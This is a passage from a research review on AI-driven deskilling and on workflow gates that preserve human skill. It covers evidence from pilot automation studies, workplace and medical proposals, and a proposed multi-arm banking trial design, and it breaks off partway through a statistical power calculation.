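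The Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, for an audit that ran from March 2014 to November 2015. The audit found that the FAA had not checked whether manual flying had increased since the alert. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.

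Two of the airlines discouraged hand flying under normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, which resembles the FAA's advice about low workload. But the airline's senior managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. A bank could make the same mistake by telling analysts to work without AI only when the office is quiet, if the office is rarely quiet.

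Training did not reliably provide manual practice. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how long pilots had to fly by hand, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. An examiner told the auditors that during tests most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", because a mistake would count against them. A test that permits a tool can therefore measure how well people use it rather than how well they work without it.

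The Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 training rule. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule would provide enough practice, and they left the recommendation open. The audit shows that a recommendation guarantees little when nobody counts how often people follow it, but it predates both the training rule's deadline and the 2022 guidance, so airlines may behave differently now.

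### Hand control lasts longer than navigation

A pilot flying by hand has to move the controls, know where the aircraft is, work out what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. These abilities seem to fade at different rates.

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots had retained their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. US rules on recent experience reflect a similar distinction. Pilots who have not flown for almost two years may still fly by sight if they carry no passengers, but they lose the right to fly on instruments, which demands more thought, after only six months.

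In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how years of automated flying had affected airline pilots' skills. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours in a simulator. They flew arrivals, landing approaches and missed approaches (in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away) with different systems switched off.

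Pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On arrival, pilots flying by hand without computer guidance missed 5 of 48 altitude assignments by more than 300 feet, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did worse when busy, missing 38% of speed assignments during the missed approach in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight management computer, which normally follows the whole route. All 16 had learned to do this in their original training, but none still practised it.

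| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify where to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without making any of the errors the researchers recorded. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the old equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

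The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the crew. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. An analyst who thinks a coverage ratio looks odd but does not open the accounts would be making a similar mistake. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

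### Why the thinking might fade

While they flew, the pilots reported about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep the skill if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose it if they stop following. If so, careful checking at approval gates would also count as practice. But pilots who concentrate poorly might both daydream and make mistakes without having lost any skill. Without earlier scores for the same 16 people, there is no way to measure how much skill any of them had lost.

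The kind of manual practice matters too. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot but left on the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which way to steer. Only two sometimes flew with everything off. Casner and colleagues think following the flight director probably does not maintain instrument-reading skills. A bank could have the same problem if its "manual" week banned AI drafts but still allowed the AI to list the points each memo should make.

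Two other studies are less reassuring about how well pilots fly by hand. In one by Michael Gillen, which the Office of Inspector General summarises, 30 experienced US airline pilots flew on basic instruments only. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs, on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard. Yet 80% had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Pilots' own reports of their practice, or their confidence in their ability, are therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

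In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who get fewer chances to land, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul work, but the result is consistent with a gradual loss of fine control in people who could still land the aircraft.

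These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only fairly large deviations and could have missed a loss of precision. Pilots' hand control seems to decline somewhat, but their thinking can fail. Credit analysis consists almost entirely of thinking, so the more worrying half of the aviation evidence applies to it. Colonoscopy requires both hand control and thinking, and a doctor could keep steering the camera skilfully while getting worse at noticing what it shows.

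### Ten minutes of manual control

None of these studies gave pilots manual practice and measured the benefit. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that came close to this and was an early direct test of an unaided interval.

Participants used a flight simulation for three sessions of 30 minutes. They had to keep the aircraft on target and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed. The groups differed in what happened to the engine task:

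- In one group, everybody took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back.
- In another, only people who had been missing too many failures took it over.
- In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

During the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing failures. The two groups that then worked manually for 10 minutes detected significantly more failures afterward than before, even though the automation was running again. This benefit was measured only over the roughly 40 minutes that remained in the experiment, so whether it would have lasted until the next day is unknown.

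The experiment measured how well people caught the automation's failures, not how well they did the engine task alone. It is therefore evidence that unaided intervals improve checking, but not that they preserve skill. The 10 unaided minutes may have refreshed people's understanding of the engine gauges, or the change of activity may have made them more alert. In the second case, a short break or a different task might have worked as well.

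The time needed for manual work depends on how long its effect lasts. If a loan officer needed 10 minutes of manual work for every 40 minutes of checking, she would spend a fifth of her day on it. If one session kept her alert all morning, it would take very little of her time. Assigning manual work only to people who have begun to miss errors could take even less time, but the bank would have to identify them. Researchers can do this in a simulation because they decide when the automation fails, while a bank would need to plant errors in its drafts.

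### What offices and hospitals would have to build

Bainbridge's proposal that operators take manual control for part of each shift is easier to adopt in a cockpit than in a bank, because flying an approach by hand takes about as long as using the autopilot. An analyst who writes a memo without AI may take hours longer, so her manager, unlike an airline, has a reason to cancel the exercise to save time.

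Pilots can also practise dangerous failures in a simulator, where examiners can compare their altitude or speed with an agreed target. Many AI-supported tasks have no comparable test of unaided skill. Two experienced bankers, for example, may disagree about whether to lend to the furniture maker. A bank could build a rough simulator, but only from old loans whose outcomes it knows. Hospitals are better placed when a later test settles the question, such as a laboratory test confirming that a growth was an adenoma. They could test doctors on recorded examinations with known findings, without putting patients at risk.

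A bank would have to change the cases from one test to the next, because analysts would soon learn to look for the warehouse sale if it appeared every year. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It recommends unexpected scenarios and wants examiners to assess a whole approach, including the planning, not just the last few miles. In the simulator study, pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in training handled the failures no better than the others, perhaps because training covered only a few familiar faults.

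Aviation has made less progress on testing how well people supervise automation, the skill an approval gate relies on. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans in the 2016 audit specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the crew's spoken call-outs. When the Office of Inspector General asked for measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate monitoring, the FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. A bank that wants to test whether its analysts are really checking the AI's drafts would have to develop much of the test itself.

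## Surveys, workplace cases and proposals for gates

Offices and hospitals started writing rules for work with AI only recently, and most accounts of these rules come from people who designed them or sell advice about them. The accounts show that organisations can run gates and that their leaders fear losing skills, but they can't show that gates preserve skill, because none reports testing staff without AI before and after introducing a gate.

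### What business leaders told BCG

The management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 70 senior executives in several industries and interviewed about a dozen other company leaders. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports that half of the executives surveyed were already seeing deskilling in their organisations. More than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years.

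BCG uses the term "distributed de-skilling" for a loss of skill among many employees at once that makes the whole organisation less capable and less resilient. This is broader than deskilling in the usual sense, because it includes juniors who never acquire a skill. The executives associated several symptoms with it:

- almost 90% cited reliance on AI output that nobody challenges,
- 53% cited slower development of junior staff,
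- more than 50% cited weaker ownership and accountability,
- 49% cited less diverse thinking,
- 43% cited fewer constructive debates,
- 34% cited less collaboration,
- 33% cited less mentoring, coaching and knowledge sharing.

These figures measure leaders' impressions, and most of the symptoms could appear without any loss of skill. An analyst who approves a draft in twenty seconds because her queue is long is relying too much on the AI, but she may still know how to read accounts. Executives could also underestimate the problem, because they mostly see finished work, which AI can improve even as the people producing it lose skill. The Turkish pupils who practised with a chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and executives are much further from the work than those pupils were.

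The sample is also small. Even if BCG had picked the 70 at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Executives who agree to discuss skill loss with a consultancy may be unusually worried about it. BCG sells advice on staffing and AI, so it benefits if companies believe they have an unsolved problem. According to the survey, only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against deskilling, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

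### Shell's rule and other workplace cases

The executives rated understanding and framing a problem as the most important skill for their companies' performance. According to Goel and colleagues, Shell makes junior staff practise this skill by requiring them to frame the problem, test assumptions and produce a baseline analysis on their own before they use AI to refine the work.

Shell's rule is a commit-first gate if the company records the baseline and blocks access to the AI until the baseline is finished. BCG's account mentions neither condition, so the rule may depend on juniors choosing to follow it. Juniors must do more than give a first answer, however. Under the same rule, the credit analyst would have to decide which questions to ask about the furniture maker as well as calculate a coverage ratio. Shell also has approval gates, at which employees must challenge the AI's output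 and assumptions before approving them, and it expects colleagues to review important work.

BCG writes that early results at Shell show better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress towards independent work. It gives no figures, comparison group or method of assessment. The better questions and clearer reasons could describe work done with AI. Faster progress towards independent work is closer to unaided skill, but a manager might let a junior work independently sooner because her AI-refined analyses look good.

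Other companies in the article set aside time for work without AI. An Indian bank holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month in all its business and support functions, with case studies, design exercises and sector briefings. A US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day AI-free hackathon. Managers can protect such events more easily than unaided work on real cases because no customer is waiting for the result. But the events provide little practice. If the bank's session took half a day, it would fill about 2% of working time. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their later examinations without AI and still found fewer adenomas than before.

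CNIL, the French data protection authority, has managers assess whether employees can challenge AI output. BCG says this strengthens accountability and sustains critical thinking, but again gives no data. Staff assessed this way may object to good drafts to impress their managers. Salesforce, a software company, found that introducing new evaluation criteria alongside new technology made employees anxious and distorted their performance, so it kept its evaluation schedule stable and changed what it rewarded.

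Some organisations also put invented facts and other AI errors into training modules to see how employees react. This resembles planting errors in real drafts, except that people on a course about AI mistakes expect to find them.

### Human gates in automated social science

None of BCG's cases compares work done with and without a gate. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* does, for an AI system that proposes research questions, designs studies, analyses data and writes papers. A human lead researcher has to approve the work at three points:

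- the research question, before seeing any results,
- the identification strategy (the argument that the data can reveal a cause and not just a correlation), before seeing the final estimates,
- publication, after seeing the results.

The comparison workflow used the same language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the same division of reasoning tasks as the gated workflow, but it had no human gates. The AI also wrote its own code to prepare and analyse the data, while the gated workflow used fixed code. The researchers ran each version 100 times on four datasets. Three experts then judged whether each study was feasible, had a credible identification strategy and reported its results consistently.

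Critical failures occurred in 72% of runs without gates and fixed code, and in 16% of runs with them. The gap was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, at 88% against 16%. The researchers think the AI was least familiar with this dataset, which has hardly appeared in published medical research. That would be a reason to concentrate gates on unusual cases, but each version was run only 25 times on each dataset.

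The main comparison changed the gates and the code together, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment that varied them separately. The table shows the share of runs that failed, with 20 runs in each cell.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

Gates reduced the failure rate by 15 percentage points with fixed code and by 25 points without it. In total, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 failed without them, a difference that is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The gated workflow in the main experiment also included AI agents that helped with approval, so any benefit of the gates may not be due entirely to human judgment.

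The researchers' method of counting failures also favours the gates. They counted a run as a success if the lead researcher found a serious flaw and refused to publish. The experts judged the identification strategy not credible in 35 of the 100 gated runs, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 flawed studies were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because the lead researcher had stopped them. Counting them would raise the gated failure rate to at least 35%, still about half the rate without gates.

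Stopping a bad study is a benefit, but this measure does not penalize rejecting good work, so a lead researcher who refused every study would have a failure rate of zero. The experts were not supposed to know which workflow had produced a study, but a record that ended in a refusal could only have come from the gated one.

In one run, a gate and fixed code worked together. The AI proposed comparing rural and urban residents to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme, but a statistical test showed that their trends differed before it began. Early AI drafts understated the problem. Later reviews treated it as a reason not to publish, and the lead researcher rejected the study. The test gave the person at the gate evidence that did not depend on the AI's description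 of its work.

The researchers did not observe how anyone behaved at the gates. They don't know whether another lead researcher would have decided differently, and they did not test whether taking part changed the lead researchers' ability to design a study.

### Proposals for training doctors

The doctors Keren, Desai and West argued for protecting unaided practice in "No Struggle, No Mastery", a 2026 opinion article in the medical journal JAMA. Desai, the chief health informatics officer at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, explained their reasoning in an interview with Joseph on the podcast *Designing for Health*.

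Desai argues that doctors have to work through problems themselves to master them, and that they need experience of ordinary cases to recognise an exception. He says identifying asthma is easier than noticing that a child who seems to have it has something else. Doctors also need to learn to question their own thinking, which they may not do if an AI always supplies the list of possible diagnoses.

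In one proposal, "commit, then compare", trainees give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Desai would use the same approach with standard treatment guidelines. Before the software recommends an antibiotic for pneumonia, it could prompt the trainee to name the two bacteria that worry them most and the drug they would choose. This would be a commit-first gate if the recommendation stayed hidden until the trainee answered.

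Another proposal is to create AI-free zones, where trainees may not use AI. A zone does not guarantee much practice, since a trainee might spend a month there and see few patients. A hospital could add a minimum number of unaided cases, perhaps for each type of illness. Desai says two trainees at his hospital showed that its electronic records can be used to track the kinds of patients each trainee has seen. He suggests using this data to direct trainees towards illnesses they have not yet encountered. A hospital could also use the records to count unaided cases.

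Enforcement would be difficult because, as Joseph points out, doctors can use AI on their own phones without the hospital's permission. A trainee could ask a chatbot for a diagnosis and enter it as her own first answer. Desai acknowledges that there is no evidence yet that these proposals are the best or only way to train doctors.

Nguyen, in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, also argues for putting human judgment first. If the AI always produces the first list of diagnoses, trainees learn to compare explanations but not to come up with them, which could lead to never-skilling. Nguyen cites a study of about 42.6 million US emergency visits for chest pain, in which only 5.1% of patients had acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. That low rate is a good reason for a doctor to consider several explanations at the start, but it isn't evidence that a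 trainee's first list would be better than the AI's, which might include a possibility she had missed.

Other proposals deal with when trainees should get access to AI. *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), a pilot study in a residency programme, covers software that writes consultation notes. It recommends that residents first master writing notes themselves and then edit every AI draft. The editing rule creates an approval gate, but a tired resident could satisfy it with a trivial change. Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool or Teammate?*, also discuss protected AI-free practice, and argue that accountability should govern how AI enters medical training, regardless of what the AI can do.

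### Taking the AI away on purpose

Doctors may also have to work where AI is unavailable, for example in remote clinics, military operations or disaster zones. Verdonk (2026), in *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters*, proposes that medical schools run AI-withdrawal exercises and set thresholds for proficiency without AI. The article is a letter that was not peer-reviewed, and Verdonk did not test either idea.

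An exercise that withdraws the AI during a simulated emergency gives every trainee some practice in coping without it. A threshold, like the qualifying rounds in competitive programming, might only identify those who already have the skill, so a medical school that wanted to improve everyone's skill would have to retrain those who fell short.

Verdonk cites an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) that measured electrical activity in the brain. People who wrote essays with AI and then had to write without it showed weaker connections between brain areas and remembered less. Verdonk calls the evidence preliminary, and writing an essay is very different from diagnosing a patient under stress.

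The letter also describes minimum unaided practice as standard in aviation, but the US regulator sets no minimum for hand flying on ordinary flights. A medical school would therefore have to decide for itself how often to run the exercises and where to set the threshold.

### Earlier fears about new tools

Some past fears about new tools proved unfounded, and Joseph gives the example of the stethoscope. Doctors adapted well to it, though some had feared that listening to the heart through an instrument, instead of with an ear on the patient's chest, would distance them from patients and damage the relationship. Joseph also suggests that some loss of skill in unaided colonoscopy may be acceptable if doctors work without AI only when the machine is broken.

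This argument holds if failures are rare and doctors keep enough skill to handle them. It is weaker if the AI makes mistakes that only a skilled doctor would notice, because then the skill matters even while the AI is working. The stethoscope is also an imperfect comparison, since it gave doctors better information but left them to interpret it.

Calculators are a closer comparison to AI because they do part of the thinking. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) recalls fears in the 1960s that calculators would destroy pupils' basic mathematical skills. The fears proved unfounded, as schools found ways to preserve core skills while shifting the emphasis to higher-order reasoning. This may not be reassuring, however, because AI increasingly takes on the judgment, interpretation and communication that are central to a doctor's expertise.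 The calculator example can also support gates, since schools acted to preserve the basic skills.

Electronic prescribing shows that a tool can be worth having even when a skill disappears. Desai says it made prescriptions faster and more accurate, but a generation of trainees has never written an order on paper, so hospitals now have to teach them to do so for when the computers fail. He does not know which skills doctors can safely give up. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, which is more optimistic about AI, suggests starting with repetitive tasks such as documentation, billing and scheduling. Yet the pilot study of AI scribes warns that writing notes also teaches trainees to reason about a case, so it is open to dispute whether documentation is safe to hand over.

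### Choosing what not to automate

An organisation can keep people involved in a task by adding a gate or by not automating the task at all. *When Not to Automate*, published by researchers at Santander AI Lab in July 2026, sets out a protocol for deciding whether to automate. The researchers describe the protocol as a research configuration, not the bank's official policy.

An assessor scores a job on a series of tests and normally stops at the first test the job fails. The four risk scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means automation is riskier.

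| Test | Condition for passing | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of automation | At least 15% | Keep the human role |
| Loss of tacit knowledge, the judgment people gain from experience | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Loss of resilience if systems fail | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Exposure to regulation | Below 0.70 | AI does the work, a person supervises |
| Damage to trust and working relationships | Below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |
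| Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI does the work, a person supervises |

Only a job that passes every test is fully automated. The score for tacit knowledge, the test most relevant to skill, is

0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3R + 0.3C,

where κ (kappa) is how far staff can write the knowledge down, R is how hard it would be to rebuild, and C is how critical the job is. For a job that needs five years' experience and a lot of expert judgment, the researchers use κ = 0.41, R = 0.44 and C = 0.64, which gives 0.56. The job passes this test, though the weighted average might still rule out full automation. A senior software architecture review scores 0.80 in another example, so the organisation would keep the human role.

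Supervision is a questionable remedy for a job that depends on skill. A loan-approval role in the UK scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so the protocol has the AI make the decisions while a person supervises. Bainbridge warned about this arrangement because the supervisor no longer practises the work. The protocol does raise the tacit-knowledge score by 0.03 a year to allow for fading knowledge, which would take the job that scored 0.56 over the threshold within five years. But the researchers chose that rate by consensus and did not measure it.

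The protocol also issues an "automation debt" warning when AI handles at least 80% of the time spent on a process, unless regulation requires a person at some step. In the paper's example, a five-step loan process triggers the warning when all five steps are automated, but not when a person must by law supervise the underwriting. The warning would stay off even if that person spent only twenty seconds approving each loan.

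Nobody has yet shown that the protocol leads to better decisions. The researchers applied it only to simplified, illustrative jobs. In three of the four main examples, the thresholds or scores could rise by at least 14% without changing the outcome, but this shows only that the arithmetic is fairly stable. The researchers have not tested whether two assessors would score the same job alike, and they acknowledge that a company could adjust the settings to justify cuts it already wanted to make. A comparison with past automation decisions was under way in July 2026 but had produced no results.

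## What a longitudinal study would have to measure

Most trials so far compare people who have AI with people who don't. A bank that already owns a drafting system needs a narrower comparison, among people using the same AI, that shows how much a particular gate changes their aided performance and their unaided skill after a stated time. The study has to measure both outcomes in the same people, because a gate may improve one at the expense of the other. The time matters because, in the mathematical models, it can take from a few months to several years for a gate's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

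### Trials that come close

No completed or registered trial appears to have addressed this question as of October 2026, although one would be easy to miss because gates go by many names.

The nearest completed trial studied patent lawyers. Autor (2025) registered it as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, planning to recruit up to 350 lawyers, give about two thirds of them a specialised drafting tool, and test everyone twice, three months apart. The primary outcomes were work quality, time taken and the lawyers' own opinions, with no separate measure of unaided skill. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 133 lawyers took part and 91 completed the trial. According to the newsletter The Signal, lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group on a later task without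 AI, and the advantage among senior lawyers was 0.45.

By a rough estimate, if the 91 lawyers were split two to one as planned, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, or about 0.45 with accurate baseline scores. The trial tested access to AI and did not compare gates.

*Learning from the machine*, a radiology study, came closer to a commit-first gate. Eight trainees read 150 chest X-rays and were then split into two matched groups. One group read the next 200 with AI as a second reader, which normally means the AI's marks appear after the radiologist's own reading. The study concluded that the AI was not an effective way to teach trainees, but with four people in each group it could easily have missed a large effect. It also had no group that saw the AI's marks first.

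Two trials registered in 2026 touch on parts of the question, though neither appears to compare gates. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, ask whether firms gain from AI because workers learn or because less productive workers leave. Lippens and Van der Linden (2026), in *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, plan to give participants a memory task after they lose access to the AI, but only at the end of the same experiment.

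The closest published design concerns fact-checking. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes assigning people at random to four conditions:

- AI that gives its verdict first,
- AI that shows evidence and requires a judgment before revealing the same verdict,
- practice without AI,
- an unrelated activity of the same length.

All participants would later judge new claims without AI. Comparing the first two conditions would test the main idea behind commit-first gates. Trattner has not yet run this trial, and it would not show what happens in a workplace with deadlines and a caseload.

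### The stock–formation gap

AI companies hold enormous amounts of data on how people use their products, but Fan argues that these data mostly show people using skills they already have (the stock) and cannot show whether they are acquiring new ones (formation). Fan calls this the stock–formation gap. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, draws on more than four million conversations, none of which shows what the user could later do alone. Controlled experiments can measure that, but they have had about a thousand participants at most, many of them students.

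A person can be in both states at once, like an experienced banker who still assesses manufacturers but has just taken on her first shipping company.

Fan's framework gives separate symbols to things that are easy to confuse. Z is the condition an organisation assigns, such as a commit-first gate. A is the thinking that a person actually does, and Y is the finished work. K₀ and K₁ are unaided skill before and after a period of use, so the change in skill is

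ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

A bank's ordinary records contain Z and Y. If one analyst works out a coverage ratio from the accounts and another types in a placeholder, both have the same Z, and their final memos may be equally good, but they differ in A and probably in ΔK.

A trial can randomise only Z, whether a gate is required, because an employer cannot assign a given amount of thinking. The trial therefore measures the effect of requiring a gate, including on people who go through it carelessly. This is also the effect the bank would get if it introduced the gate.

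### Assigning teams to gates

Suppose several banks run a year-long trial with analysts who write credit memos that take about four hours each with the AI's help. The banks would assign whole teams to each arm because colleagues share drafts and habits. Otherwise, an analyst who had to commit to a ratio before seeing the AI's draft could ask a colleague who was allowed to open it immediately for the draft's figure.

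The full trial has six arms:

- **Free AI use:** analysts open the draft whenever they like and need not record a decision about it.
- **Approval gate:** on every memo.
- **Approval gate with extra time:** the same, with ten more minutes allowed for each memo.
- **Commit-first gate:** on every memo's ratio and recommendation, which takes about ten minutes.
- **Unaided interval:** a randomly chosen tenth of memos.
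- **No AI:** analysts write every memo themselves.

The banks need the no-AI arm to find out whether free use harms skill, not to compare gates with free use. If commit-first analysts score higher than the free-use group, the gate may have prevented a loss of skill or added a gain, and only the no-AI arm can help show which. Even then, Trattner warns that scoring below people who practised without AI does not prove that anyone got worse, because both groups may have improved.

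*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) shows why a study needs this arm. Over four weeks, participants judged the truth of information before, during and after using AI. Their accuracy on new items just after using AI was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in the first session. But as Trattner points out, no group worked without AI for the whole four weeks, so boredom or harder items could also explain the fall.

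Withholding AI for a year is sometimes unethical. In a hospital where AI is known to find more tumours, doctors would miss more of them in the no-AI arm. At a bank, the main objection is that some staff would fall behind colleagues who have a useful tool. A fairer option is to introduce the software to teams in random order and use those still waiting for it as the no-AI arm.

One year may be too short if skill changes slowly, but longer trials are possible. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites Oreopoulos and Low's two-year school experiment with an AI tutor.

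### Separating judgment from extra time

The commit-first gate adds about ten minutes to a memo. If it improves skill, the cause may be the first judgment or the extra time spent with the accounts. The extra-time arm separates these explanations by giving analysts the same ten minutes with the draft already open, without requiring them to enter their own answer.

Suppose commit-first analysts end the year 0.30 standard deviations ahead of those with an ordinary approval gate, and analysts with extra time end 0.25 ahead. Extra time would explain most of the gain, and a bank could relax its deadlines without redesigning its software. If the extra-time group gained nothing, committing to a judgment first would be the more likely cause. The banks should check the logs each month, because the comparison fails if commit-first analysts start taking 20 minutes while the extra-time group still gets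 ten.

Teams in all arms should work the same paid hours. Slower teams will then finish fewer memos, and the researchers will count that loss among the gate's drawbacks.

This control cannot show why judging first helps. Judging first may prevent anchoring, force people to read the accounts or make them feel responsible for the answer. Trattner notes that randomly assigning an interface shows the effect of the whole interface, not of any single part. In an experiment by Liao and Sundar (2026) that Trattner cites, requiring people to verify an AI's claims lowered their trust in a misleading assistant but did not detectably change their sense of being in control.

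### What to measure

The main outcome is unaided skill. Every analyst takes a supervised test before the trial, after three, six and twelve months, and three months after the trial ends. Each test uses new cases with defensible answers, which are easiest to produce if experts write fictional accounts around a known problem like the warehouse sale. Analysts may use a calculator and the bank's manual but no AI. Expert markers score the ratio, the recommendation and the reasons without knowing which arm each analyst is in.

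The test has to resemble the job. Fan used existing data on 181 university students, who scored higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI. The banks can avoid this problem by randomly drawing aided and unaided cases from the same pool.

Long tests take up a lot of working time. Fan cites evidence that as few as 14 open-ended questions, marked by a language model, can give reliable scores. If each question were a 20-minute case, one test would take 4 hours and 40 minutes, and all five would take each analyst about three working days. To shorten the tests, the banks could mix a few full cases with shorter questions about individual accounts.

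To measure how well analysts check the AI, the banks plant known errors in a small share of live drafts, at the same rate in every arm that uses AI. A second reviewer removes any errors the analysts miss before the drafts reach the credit committee. The researchers count both the errors analysts catch and the correct passages they make wrong. Some planted errors should be mistakes that analysts also make, since a commit-first gate can miss those.

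Measuring aided performance requires data on both quality and time. Senior bankers rate a sample of finished memos without knowing which study arm each came from, and the software records how long each memo took. Analysts' own estimates of their time are less reliable. The patent lawyers reported their own times, and the estimated saving was about ten minutes on a 112-minute task in the first round but inconclusive after 90 days, according to La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*.

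The researchers also switch the AI off for half a day without warning. This shows how a team copes with deadlines and real customers during an outage, which a scheduled test cannot show. But the drop in performance is a poor measure of skill. Suppose analysts get 85% of cases right with the AI and 65% without it, a drop of 20 points. If a better model raises the first figure to 90%, the drop grows to 25 points even though nobody has lost any skill. Trattner calls this drop the tool-removal cost and keeps it separate from the effect of earlier practice on later unaided work.

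For each test case, analysts estimate the probability that their answer is right. An analyst who averages 80% confidence and 60% accuracy is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A correlation between confidence and accuracy would miss this if everyone were overconfident by the same amount, so the researchers should report both the gap and the correlation. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, players' sense of how well they had done correlated moderately with their results, at 0.41 for those who had used AI and 0.43 for those who had not. De Jong cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which AI improved people's work but left them too confident in its accuracy.

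The last test comes after all teams have worked under the same rules for three months. Comparing it with the test at month 12 shows whether a gap between the arms widens, closes or stays the same. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who completed a task with AI scored 41% on a quiz straight afterwards, and those without AI scored 53%. After 48 hours the scores were 39% and 52%. The students with AI therefore learned less in the session but did not forget faster.

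The late test also shows whether analysts have come to depend on the gate. De Jong raises this risk in discussing "skill-sustaining reliance", the use of AI in ways that keep people able to judge for themselves. If the analysts' scores fall back to the free-use group's level within three months, the gate supported their judgment without producing a lasting improvement.

### When the tests themselves teach

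People usually improve when they repeat a similar test, because they get used to the format and practise the skill. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people without AI got faster within a single session. An analyst's higher score after a year may therefore come partly from taking the tests.

Comparing arms solves the problem if taking the tests raises everyone's scores equally. Suppose all arms start at 60 points, and after a year the free-use arm scores 62 and the commit-first arm 68. If testing added 4 points to both scores, free use lowered skill by 2 points and commit-first raised it by 4, but the 6-point difference between them is still correct.

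But the tests may help the free-use group more, because they are almost the only unaided practice it gets. If testing added 6 points to the free-use group's score and 2 to the commit-first group's, the scores without testing would have been 56 and 66. The measured difference would then be 6 points instead of the true 10.

Avoiding repeated cases and withholding the answers until the trial ends would reduce these effects but not remove them. To measure what remains, the researchers could randomly choose a third of the teams in each arm to skip the tests at three and six months. If those teams score lower at month 12 than the teams that took every test, the difference shows how much the latter learned from the two extra tests. Comparing that difference across arms shows whether some arms learned more from them. Trattner recommends treating the testing schedule as part of what each arm receives,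 so that nobody assumes the result would be the same without it.

### How many people the trial needs

Small samples are common in this field. Fan cites a review by Liang and colleagues (2026) in which only 21% of 56 studies met minimum standards for statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose the banks want to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in unaided skill between two arms. If the standard deviation on the test is 15 points, the difference is 4.5 points, and the average analyst in the better arm would outscore about 62% of analysts in the other. The banks want 80% power and use a two-sided test at the 5% level, so if the gate had no effect, they would still get a significant result one time in twenty.

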